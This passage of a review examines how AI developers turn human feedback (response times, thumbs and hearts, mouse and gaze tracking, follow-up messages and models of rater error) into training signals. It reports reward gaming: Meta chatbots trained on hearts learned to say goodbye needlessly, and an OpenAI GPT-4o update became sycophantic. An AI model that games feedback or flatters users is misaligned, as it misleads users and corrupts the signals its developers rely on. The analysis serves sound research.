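The same paper contains the most relevant test for AI training, because it uses response times from people comparing AI answers. In the MultiPref dataset, 227 annotators judged 10,461 pairs of answers, with four judgments per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and repeated the experiment 30 times. They tested the models on held-out MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench 2.

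| Information added to the choices | MultiPref accuracy | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Annotators' times | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 73.9% | 53.2% |

Ranking pairs by real response times did no better than ranking them at random, and on RewardBench 2 both were worse than using choices alone. The small gains on MultiPref probably come from the ranking loss reducing overfitting, since a random order produced nearly the same gain. Stopping the ordinary training earlier raised its MultiPref accuracy to 74.2%. The method can benefit from a good signal, since the RewardBench 2 score rose to 55.6% when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how much the four annotators agreed.

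The recorded time in MultiPref included choosing a response, rating the strength of the preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and giving reasons. The result is therefore strong evidence against using whatever times a labelling site has stored, but only weak evidence against timing a single click. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times. The obvious next step would be a dataset that times only the decision.

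### What else affects the clock

When raters compare AI answers, the largest problem is reading time. In MultiPref, an annotator's times typically correlated at 0.47 with the length of the texts and only −0.08 with how strongly the four annotators agreed. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the second correlation to −0.05, because longer texts also tended to divide people slightly more. If reading two answers takes about a minute, give or take 15 seconds, a difference of a second or two in deciding will be almost undetectable.

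Echenique and colleagues can correct for a reading time that is the same for every answer. Even a small constant delay removes the very fast answers they use to estimate the boundary, so their original estimate grows without limit. They recover both the boundary and the delay by combining three values of *λ*. They leave randomly varying reading times for future work and suggest treating text length as one of the features that influence the drift.

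Sawarni and colleagues state that a mistake in the assumed reading time has only a second-order effect on their method, but this doesn't seem to follow, because the new loss protects against errors in the fitted mean time, not in the recorded times. Suppose the recorded times in the earlier example still include 0.048 of reading time. The fitted mean is then too long by the same amount, so *T* − *t* averages zero and the correction disappears. The estimated gap is 1.82 instead of 2, as with the simpler loss.

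Distraction lengthens response times, which makes preferences look weaker. If a rater with a drift of 2 is interrupted on 5% of comparisons, and each interruption adds 10 units of time, the mean time doubles and the simple ratio of choice to time falls by half. Sawarni and colleagues suggest capping long times. The weights of Echenique and colleagues are already close to zero for very slow answers, so the same interruptions would reduce the estimate by about 5%.

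Fast careless answers harm that method more. With a boundary of 1, a click after 0.05 units has a weight of 19, the same as 19 answers that each took 0.5 units. If 1% of answers were such clicks and all favoured the option on the left, they would shift the average by 0.19 towards it. Randomising the options' positions would cancel this bias but leave a lot of noise, and the clicks would also distort the estimated boundary. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that careless fast annotators may be one reason ungrouped times did worse than a random order on MultiPref.

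Differences in caution are harder to detect. Echenique and colleagues prove that when boundaries vary between people, the boundary their method estimates approaches the lowest one in the crowd. Suppose half the raters have a boundary of 1, the other half have a boundary of 2, and everyone prefers A by 1 unit. The method uses weights for a boundary of 1, so it treats the cautious raters' slow answers as near-indifference and estimates their preference at about 0.14. The estimated average for the crowd is then 0.57 instead of 1. If the cautious half preferred B by 1 unit instead, the method would estimate a clear preference for A even though the true average is zero. Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each type of task, but one answer per person is not enough to estimate individual boundaries.

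Raters may also change their behaviour if they know they are being timed, which none of the three papers tested. In the model, if a rater with a drift of 1 feels hurried and lowers their boundary from 1 to 0.5, they answer more than three times as fast (0.23 instead of 0.76), but their chance of choosing the answer they prefer falls from 88% to 73%. A developer who still assumed a boundary of 1 would mistake the faster answers for stronger preferences. Raters who learned that quick answers count for more could also exaggerate a preference by clicking sooner.

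### From preference strength to belief

Even with perfect timing, these methods estimate a drift and treat it as the difference in value between two options. But response time can reflect how easy a choice is more than how much it matters. For example, raters may immediately reject an answer because of a typo they hardly care about, yet hesitate between two doses of a medicine even though one is dangerous.

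The evidence that response time measures confidence is indirect. Sawarni and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which faster decisions went with stronger preferences, but none of the three papers includes people's ratings of their own confidence. The drift-diffusion model predicts a link between time and accuracy only when questions differ in difficulty, which it represents as drift. Suppose half the questions have a drift of 2 towards the right answer and half have a drift of 0.5, with a boundary of 1. An answer that takes 0.25 units of time is then 90% likely to be right, and one that takes 2 units is 75% likely.

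Like a reward model's prediction, σ(2*bv*) is the probability that a rater will choose an answer, not the probability that the answer is correct. Raters persuaded by an error may choose the wrong answer quickly as well as consistently.

To turn response times into probabilities that factual answers are correct, a project would need questions with known answers. It could fit a model that predicts how often an answer is right from the response time, the rater and the length of the text, then check the model's calibration on other such questions. The resulting probabilities would estimate the raters' accuracy, which could differ from their confidence. To test whether response times also track confidence, the project could offer some raters a bet on each answer at randomly drawn odds and see whether they accept more often when they answered faster.

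## Reactions, thumbs and mouse movements from users

People who use a deployed assistant usually want help with something and, unlike raters who compare answers, haven't agreed to judge what they read. Some still click a thumbs-up, add a heart or complain in their next message, and everyone with a mouse makes movements that can be recorded. Developers can collect these signals in enormous numbers without paying for labels. The signals are harder to interpret than a rater's answer, because users choose whether to react and the same reaction can have many causes.

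### Who reacts

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback such as thumbs, and that these users often hold extreme opinions. It cites a software vendor's blog post, which is weaker evidence than a count from usage logs. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives a count from logs for a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so up to a third of the developers may have rated at least one turn. The share of users who react is therefore hard to interpret without a time period.

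*Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Of the 78 who gave a reason for not submitting feedback, 27 had been unaware of the option and 21 lacked the time or interest, which are reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

Low response rates would do little harm if pleased and displeased users reacted equally often. Suppose 60% of 1,000 users are pleased, and 3% of the pleased users react but only 1% of the displeased ones do. The developer receives 18 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, so 82% of the reactions are positive. If displeased users were the ones who reacted three times as often, only 33% would be positive. Collecting more reactions doesn't help, because very different groups of users can produce the same counts:

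| Pleased users | Pleased users who react | Displeased users who react | Thumbs-up per 1,000 | Thumbs-down per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 0.57% | 18 | 4 |
| 60% | 3% | 1% | 18 | 4 |
| 82% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 18 | 4 |

Without an assumption about the silent users, the developer knows only that between 1.8% and 99.6% of users are pleased.

To correct the bias, the developer needs answers from people who would not have reacted on their own. One way to get them is to survey users picked at random. If 400 of them answer and 60% are pleased, the standard error is about 2.4 points. If the developer then works out that pleased users react 3% of the time and displeased users 1%, they can count each thumbs-up as 33 users and each thumbs-down as 100. These weights hold only for similar users and tasks, so a developer would need separate ones for coding and companionship, for example. The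 survey also needs a high response rate. If 70% of the chosen users answer and 60% of those are pleased, the true share of pleased users among those chosen could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

The direction of the bias may differ between channels. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns contained negative sentiment about the previous answer and 1% contained positive sentiment. *DRIFT* uses a public set of ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. People have a reason to complain if they want a better answer, but they can move on from a good one without comment. GPT-4 learned what counts as dissatisfaction from conversations that users had rated with thumbs, so the minority who click influenced how everyone else's conversations were labelled.

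### What silence means

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's lack of reaction as missing information instead of disapproval. Its example of a reaction is copying an answer, which users do only if they like the answer and are also inclined to act on it. Someone may copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but people rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoy it.

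Let *f* be the probability that a user likes an answer and *g* the probability that a user who likes it copies it. The chance of a copy is *fg*, and if no copy occurs, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

*f*(1 − *g*) / (1 − *fg*).

If *f* is 60% and *g* is 3%, the fact that a user didn't copy an answer lowers the chance that they liked it only from 60% to 59%. If *g* is 80%, it lowers the chance to 23%. The method trains one network to estimate *f* and another to estimate *g*, then uses the formula to calculate how much each uncopied answer should count as liked or disliked.

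Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities are right. But copy rates reveal only the product of *f* and *g*. If 60% of users like an answer and 3% of those copy it, the copy rate is the same as if 3% like it and 60% of those copy it. The networks can't distinguish these cases from copies alone, though responses from a random sample of users would separate them. The experiments simulated which users would react, using existing datasets of ratings, so they don't establish that the method can recover real users' inclination to copy.

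### Predicting a heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a "love" reaction, to any answer, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive this reaction. The loss is again the logarithmic score, so the model estimates the probability that someone will click the heart. That probability can be low even when nearly everyone is satisfied.

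It is also not the probability of a click in normal use. Han and colleagues raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%, because hearts are so rare. To undo this, one would have to divide the predicted odds by about 111, which turns a prediction of 10% into 0.1% and one of 50% into 0.9%. The average prediction for the baseline chatbot was 2.2%, although its live rate was 0.1%. Han and colleagues did check calibration, but they say only that the curves "look reasonable". They give no figures and don't say whether they had corrected for the extra hearts.

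The model scored an answer that received a heart higher than one that didn't 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. That is useful for deciding which version to release, but a correlation can be this high even if every predicted rate is 22 times too large.

Hearts are somewhat correlated with longer-term behaviour. When the share of a new user's first-day answers that received hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations may arise because people who already like chatbots both click more and return more often.

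Han and colleagues then trained chatbots with separate rewards for higher predictions, helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
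| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% in the two trained versions, and the answers became more cheerful. Goodbyes also became more common, because users often send a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations unnecessarily, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

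P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers and sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Hearts seem to measure momentary warmth, and they contain little information about whether users believe what the chatbot told them.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

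OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with newer data and changes to how memory was handled. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

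OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs, which it had also added to the model's training, so learning to attract a thumbs-up would also improve the model's results in the trial. Meta's live test has a similar weakness as evidence of satisfaction, because it counted the same hearts that the chatbots had learned to attract. Asking a random sample of users some days later whether the advice had turned out well would be a more independent check.

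### Mouse movements and gaze

Clicks on hearts and thumbs are deliberate, but users also move the mouse and their eyes while they read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, June 2026) released a dataset of these movements from 59 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and 1,336 tasks. In each task, a worker chose an unfamiliar topic and asked AI models at least three questions about it. In 695 tasks the worker compared two answers side by side, and in the other 641 they rated one answer at a time. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

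The researchers turned these records into features, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached in it, and used them to predict which of two answers the worker preferred.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only | 55% |
| Selected text and gaze features | 61% |
| Selected text and mouse features | 63% |
| Selected text, mouse and gaze features | 64% |

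The increase from 55% to 64% probably overstates the benefit. The text-only figure comes from a language model and the others from random forests, which combine many decision trees. Chang and colleagues also chose the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset before testing on parts of it, so the test data influenced the choice. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. Adding the selected features to the language model raised its accuracy from 55% to 59%.

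Reading behaviour seems to show which answer holds a person's attention. Workers generally read further into answers they preferred. The mouse followed the eyes closely on long answers, which workers had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. Unlike the decision times in the previous section, reading behaviour shows where people spent their time. But a person may linger over an answer because it is good or confusing, or because they are checking a suspicious claim. The study did not measure how sure workers were of their choices.

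Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models further. Another AI model scored their answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training. Scores rose by an average of 0.12 points with the text-only predictions and 0.35 with mouse data added, with standard errors of about 0.05. Adding gaze data as well slightly improved the predictions but reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam estimates are noisy. Training on the workers' stated choices raised scores by only 0.11 points. Chang and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which gives more weight to confident predictions, whereas the stated choices included no measure of confidence. They do not report whether the predicted preferences were calibrated.

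The movements barely helped to predict how a worker would rate a single answer from 1 to 5. The model explained about 5% of the variation in ratings (R² of about 0.05), so its typical error was only 2.5% smaller than that of guessing the average every time. Workers used the scale differently from one another and rarely changed their rating within a session, which left little variation for reading behaviour to explain. Even so, the result gives no support for inferring a degree of satisfaction, let alone a probability, from mouse movements.

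### Approval and rejection in the next message

A user's next message often contains a judgment of the last answer, such as "still doesn't work" or "good, now add a button". For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team collected conversations between senior software engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A language model read 535,737 rounds and labelled each of the engineers' messages as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous work. Of the messages after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. These shares depend partly on the labelling rules, because the model had instructions to choose "neutral" when in doubt and "negative" when a message contained both praise and criticism.

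The judge also gave each label a confidence of high, medium or low. The instructions define high confidence to mean that a message has virtually no other reasonable interpretation, so the rating describes the judge's confidence in its own reading. About 82% of the negative labels had high confidence, compared with 19% of the neutral ones. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that engineers express rejection with greater certainty, but a tentative criticism can also be easy to recognize. If an engineer writes "I may be wrong, but isn't this sorted backwards?", the judge can label the message negative with high confidence even though the engineer isn't sure that the code is faulty.

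To test calibration, one could ask engineers what they had meant and count how often the labels at each level were right. The Qwen Team reports no such test. It does report that 61% of messages were negative in conversations that failed and 8% in those that succeeded, but the same judge decided which conversations had failed. Nam and colleagues checked whether software had read sentiment correctly for the Google assistant by comparing its labels with those of two researchers. The labels matched in 75% of cases, and in 85% for negative messages. The average sentiment of a developer's messages correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether the developer used the assistant again in the following weeks.

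The labels are still useful for training. The Qwen Team trained a model to raise the probability of work that engineers had approved and lower the probability of work they had rejected. Compared with ordinary training on the same conversations, this raised the share of tasks solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. The training used only whether each judgment was positive or negative, not its confidence level. Leaving out the rejected work lowered the average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. An engineer may reject a long piece of work because of one mistake, so a negative message doesn't mean that all of the work was bad.

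A user may complain because of a requirement they hadn't stated, such as asking for a pasta recipe and mentioning only afterwards that it must be vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used an AI model to sort real complaints and corrections. The model judged that 48% should apply to everyone who asks the same question and that the rest reflected one user's wishes. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions.

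Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked two AI models to revise the criticised answers, with and without the user's follow-up. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the follow-up and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. The exact figures are uncertain, because the AI judge that scored the revisions agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real conversations. The follow-ups also helped on artificial errors, where the judge and the annotators agreed much more. A user's words can therefore contain information about what went wrong that a thumbs-down would omit.

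### Turning a reaction into a probability

None of these studies asked users for a probability and compared it with their reactions, so nobody has shown that reactions reflect how strongly users believe something. As with response times, a developer could still use questions with known answers to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct given a user's reaction. Suppose 80% of answers to those questions are correct, and users give a thumbs-up to 3% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, 24 correct and 4 wrong ones get a thumbs-up, so an answer with a thumbs-up is 86% likely to be correct.

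This estimate could become wrong as soon as training changes the assistant. If the assistant learned to make wrong answers more flattering, and 4% of them now received a thumbs-up, an answer with a thumbs-up would have a 75% chance of being correct, compared with 80% for answers in general. A thumbs-up would then be evidence against an answer's correctness. The developer would have to measure the reaction rates again after each round of training.

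### Consent and privacy

All these methods reduce raters' work by using the behaviour of people who came for another purpose. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up knows they are giving feedback, though perhaps not that it may train a model. People move their mouse and eyes without intending to give feedback at all. Chang and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics board and consent from the workers, stored no video, and removed worker identifiers before releasing the data. They warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent. Meta's study relied on the chatbot's terms of service and was reviewed by an internal board, and the researchers analysed conversations with identifying details removed.

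A company that wants to train models on gaze data or private conversations should ask for consent separately, rather than rely on users having accepted its general terms. It should explain this use and let people refuse without losing the service. It can reduce the privacy risk further by calculating a few features on the user's device, such as the seconds spent on each answer, and discarding the raw movements. Follow-up messages are harder to make anonymous, because they may contain names, medical details or an employer's code. Employees also need a real option to refuse, since an employer could use the same logs to assess their work.

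Asking for consent creates another selection problem, because people who agree to tracking may differ from those who refuse. A developer can estimate part of the difference by asking random samples of both groups the same short question about satisfaction, without tracking anyone who refused.

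## Statistical models of rater error

Raters sometimes misread a question, click the wrong button or guess. If a project knows how often this happens, it can work backwards from the answers. Suppose 80% of raters would call a comment offensive if they answered carefully, but slips reverse one answer in ten. The share of yes votes is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. In general, if *s* is the observed share and *ε* is the flip rate, the careful share is

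(*s* − *ε*) / (1 − 2*ε*),

which turns 74% back into 80%. The result depends on the assumed flip rate. Assuming 20% gives 90%, and assuming no flips leaves the share at 74%. The votes fit all three assumptions equally well, just as an expert's choices between pairs of values fit any noise level. The correction also magnifies chance errors in the share, by a factor of 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at a rate of 40%. At 50% the answers contain no information.

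Developers can correct a training loss in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. For each pair, the developer calculates the loss with the label as given and with it reversed, multiplies the first by 1 − *ε*, subtracts *ε* times the second, and divides the difference by 1 − 2*ε*. Averaged over random flips, the result equals the loss on the correct labels.

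### Inferring the answer behind the votes

A single flip rate ignores differences between raters. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model gives each rater an error table with the probability of each possible answer for each possible true answer. For yes-or-no questions, the table needs only two numbers: how often the rater says yes when the truth is yes, and how often they say no when the truth is no. The model assumes that each item has one true answer, which nobody observes, and that raters make their errors independently.

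If the analyst knows the tables, Bayes' rule turns votes into a probability. Suppose three raters, each right 80% of the time, vote yes, yes and no on a claim with even prior odds. These votes have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is false. The claim is therefore true with probability 0.128/0.160, or 80%, the same as after a single yes vote, because the no cancels one yes.

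This 80% is the analyst's probability given the votes, and it may not match any rater's own belief. The calculation uses only how often such raters are right, so the result is the same whether they are all certain of their answers or barely leaning towards them.

Usually the analyst doesn't know the tables and has to estimate them together with the answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps, which the analyst repeats until the numbers stop changing:

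1. Use the current error tables, and the current estimate of how common each answer is, to calculate the probability of each possible truth for every item.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to recount each rater's answers and update the tables.

Suppose three claims currently have probabilities of 80%, 90% and 30% of being true, and a rater answered yes, yes and no. The rater's estimated chance of saying yes to a true claim becomes (0.8 + 0.9)/(0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 85%.

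An analyst can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of claims, Ann and Cat on 66%, and Ben and Cat on 62%. If their errors are independent and equally common for true and false claims, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% fit these figures. So do accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing every answer leaves the agreement rates unchanged. The analyst must therefore also assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

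*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows how much the tables can help when the assumptions hold. In its simulations, with three to seven votes per item, the Dawid–Skene model recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points when there were no adversarial raters.

Shared errors make the model overconfident. If the two raters who said yes had copied the same web page, their answers would be worth only one vote as evidence. The no vote would cancel it, and the probability would be 50% instead of 80%. Estimating the tables can make this worse, because two people who copy the same source often agree and so look accurate. The overconfidence also grows with the number of votes.

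An extension called GLAD gives each item a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the rater's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when the easiness is 1, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.25. Votes on difficult items count for less, although the model still treats the remaining errors as independent.

### Error tables for preference labels

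In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues applied error tables to comparisons of AI answers. They treated a tie as a third possible truth and a third possible vote, so each table has nine entries. They used the MultiPref comparisons from the response-time experiment and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so they treated each of the six positions in the list of labels as a separate rater, though each position may mix labels from many people.

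Huang and colleagues kept the most probable verdict for each pair, dropped the inferred ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. Inferred ties made up 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, compared with 12% in both datasets when every vote counted equally. An inferred tie can mean that two answers are equally good or that people prefer different ones, and the error tables don't distinguish these cases.

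The average reliability score in MultiPref was 0.65, compared with 0.33 for a rater who ignored the answers. The lowest scores mostly belonged to raters who had labelled very few pairs, so these scores may be due more to limited data than to carelessness.

The table shows the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on MultiPref with DPO, against versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks.

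| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counted equally | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without pairs of low stated confidence | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred answers only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Inferred answers and agreement weights | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

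Most of the improvement came from the inferred answers. Across two datasets, two language models and three training methods, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all 12 cases, by a median of 2.4 points. Error tables also helped more than the annotators' own confidence ratings, but Huang and colleagues used those ratings only to discard pairs. They didn't test whether the inferred probabilities were calibrated, so the results are evidence that the training data improved but not that the probabilities were accurate.

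*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a simpler model of error to rank items. It assumes each rater judges attentively with probability *q*, following the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise tosses a coin. Half of the coin tosses match the answer the rater would have given if attentive, so a *q* of 80% corresponds to a flip rate of 10%.

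The method, first released in 2025, alternates between estimating which comparisons were attentive and updating the items' scores and the raters' qualities. Suppose a rater has a *q* of 80%. If they pick an option that the current scores favour at 90%, the chance that they were paying attention is 88%. If they pick the other option, the chance is 44%. Prior distributions keep the estimates from becoming extreme when a rater has made few comparisons.

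Aczel and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of 28 image-compression models. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method put the official winner first.

| Raters | All raters treated alike | Older model of rater quality | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed checks of eyesight and display | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| No such screening | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
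| Both groups together | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

The new method helped most when the raters were unreliable, though it barely improved the rest of the ranking. In a simulation with equally good items, it wrongly reported a difference at the 99% confidence level slightly less than 1% of the time, so its error estimates were sound there. It needs several raters with several comparisons each, and it can't represent a rater who is reliably wrong, because the lowest value of *q*, zero, means guessing. Mabyduck, a company that sells such evaluations and employed two of the three authors, funded the image study.

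### Training on labels that may be reversed

Many preference datasets have one label per pair, so the main evidence that a label is wrong is that it contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on this kind of detection. Suppose careful raters choose A 90% of the time, and a label is equally likely to be flipped or intact. Even an analyst who knows the 90% exactly will be wrong at least 10% of the time about whether the label was flipped. If careful raters choose A 55% of the time, the minimum error is 45%, so an analyst with one label can barely tell a slip from an honest answer to a close question.

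When a dataset identifies its raters, a developer can combine the model's prediction with each rater's record to estimate the probability that a label is correct. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each rater's reliability during training. If the model gives a rater's choice a 70% probability and the rater is 80% reliable, the label is correct with probability 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 90%. If the model gives the choice a 20% probability, the result falls to 50%. Cao and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers raters' true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated and are not all 50%. If they were all 50%, raters' answers would not show who is reliable.

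In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) treat every label as part correct, part flipped and part tie, with weights that depend on how strongly the model agrees with the label. They warn that these weights are not calibrated probabilities. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs on which annotators diverged, and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The weights therefore contain only a little information about human disagreement.

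Luo and colleagues tested several methods after randomly flipping labels in a set of about 20,000 comparisons. They used a reward model to compare each trained language model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good by that measure.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
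| Correction for a known flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Cho and colleagues | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Knowing the flip rate recovered only part of the loss. The two newer methods stayed above 50% even with 30% of labels flipped. Undoing the flips can't fully explain this, because it would only restore the original data. The methods may also have corrected mistakes already in that data or made training more cautious.

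Good win rates are weak evidence that a method can find the wrong labels. When 30% of labels were flipped, only 30% of the total correction by Cho and colleagues' method fell on flipped pairs, no more than chance. Luo and colleagues' method put 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, but it flagged only about 30% of the flips, and at most half of its flags were right. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own test, where a flipped pair received a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

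### What stated probabilities add

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) measured how much error models can gain from stated probabilities in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*. They asked 376 people to judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true (451,200 ratings in total). People had 20 seconds to click on a scale from 0 to 100%. The table shows how often each method, given many ratings per claim, put a claim on the correct side of 50%.

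| Method | Correct | Needs known answers |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rating | 62% | No |
| Majority vote | about 70% | No |
| Average rating | 75% | No |
| Average of the log odds | 77% | No |
| Average of the log odds, corrected for each person | 82% | Yes (600 claims) |
| Joint estimation of people and claims | 83% | No |

The individual correction divides each person's log odds by an overconfidence factor and adjusts for any tendency to say true or false. If someone's factor is 2, a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). Applying one correction to the whole group didn't improve accuracy, because people differed in how they used the scale.

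Joint estimation extends the Dawid–Skene model from two answers to five by dividing the scale into five bands. It estimates how often each person uses each band for true and for false claims. If someone picks the top band for 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a rating in that band from them triples the odds that the claim is true, whatever the exact percentage. The model estimates these rates from the pattern of ratings, without labels showing which claims are true.

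Stinson and colleagues converted every rating to a yes or a no and fitted the ordinary Dawid–Skene model to find out what binary answers would have given. The five-band model separated true from false claims significantly better, so stated probabilities added information even after the model had allowed for each person's accuracy. However, part of the rise from 70% to 83% came from modelling individuals. The experiment can't show whether people asked only for a yes or a no would have answered faster or more accurately.

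Accuracy didn't guarantee calibration. Adding people's log odds is right if their evidence is independent, and averaging them is right if they all share the same evidence. On the real claims, adding gave overconfident probabilities and averaging gave underconfident ones. Joint estimation also gave overconfident probabilities because it assumes that raters' errors are independent. Stinson and colleagues corrected this using 100 claims whose truth was known, after which the probabilities were well calibrated on 950 other claims.

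Each person in this study rated 1,200 claims, far more than many raters label. For crowds where each person gives only one rating, Stinson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the average and distribution of each claim's ratings. The model reached about 83% accuracy with 75 ratings per claim, but it needed about 100 claims with known answers.

### Uncertainty or carelessness

An honest rater who is 51% sure of a claim and answers in proportion to that belief says yes 51% of the time. An expert who is certain the claim is true, but is attentive only 2% of the time and otherwise guesses, also says yes 51% of the time, since 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. No amount of data on this one claim can distinguish these two raters. The table also includes an honest rater who always gives the answer they think is more likely, and an easy true claim about which both honest raters are 99% sure.

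| Rater | Yes to the hard claim | Same answer if asked again | Yes to the easy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, gives the likelier answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Honest, answers in proportion to belief | 51% | 50% | 99% |
| Careless expert | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Repeating a hard question can identify an honest rater whose answer stays the same, but it can't distinguish an honest rater who wavers from a careless expert. Hard questions with known answers can't distinguish them either, because both raters are right about half the time. Easy claims can, because an honest rater is less unsure about them, while a careless rater guesses just as often. Stinson and colleagues included ten trivially easy claims, such as "All fish can fly", and excluded people who failed on them.

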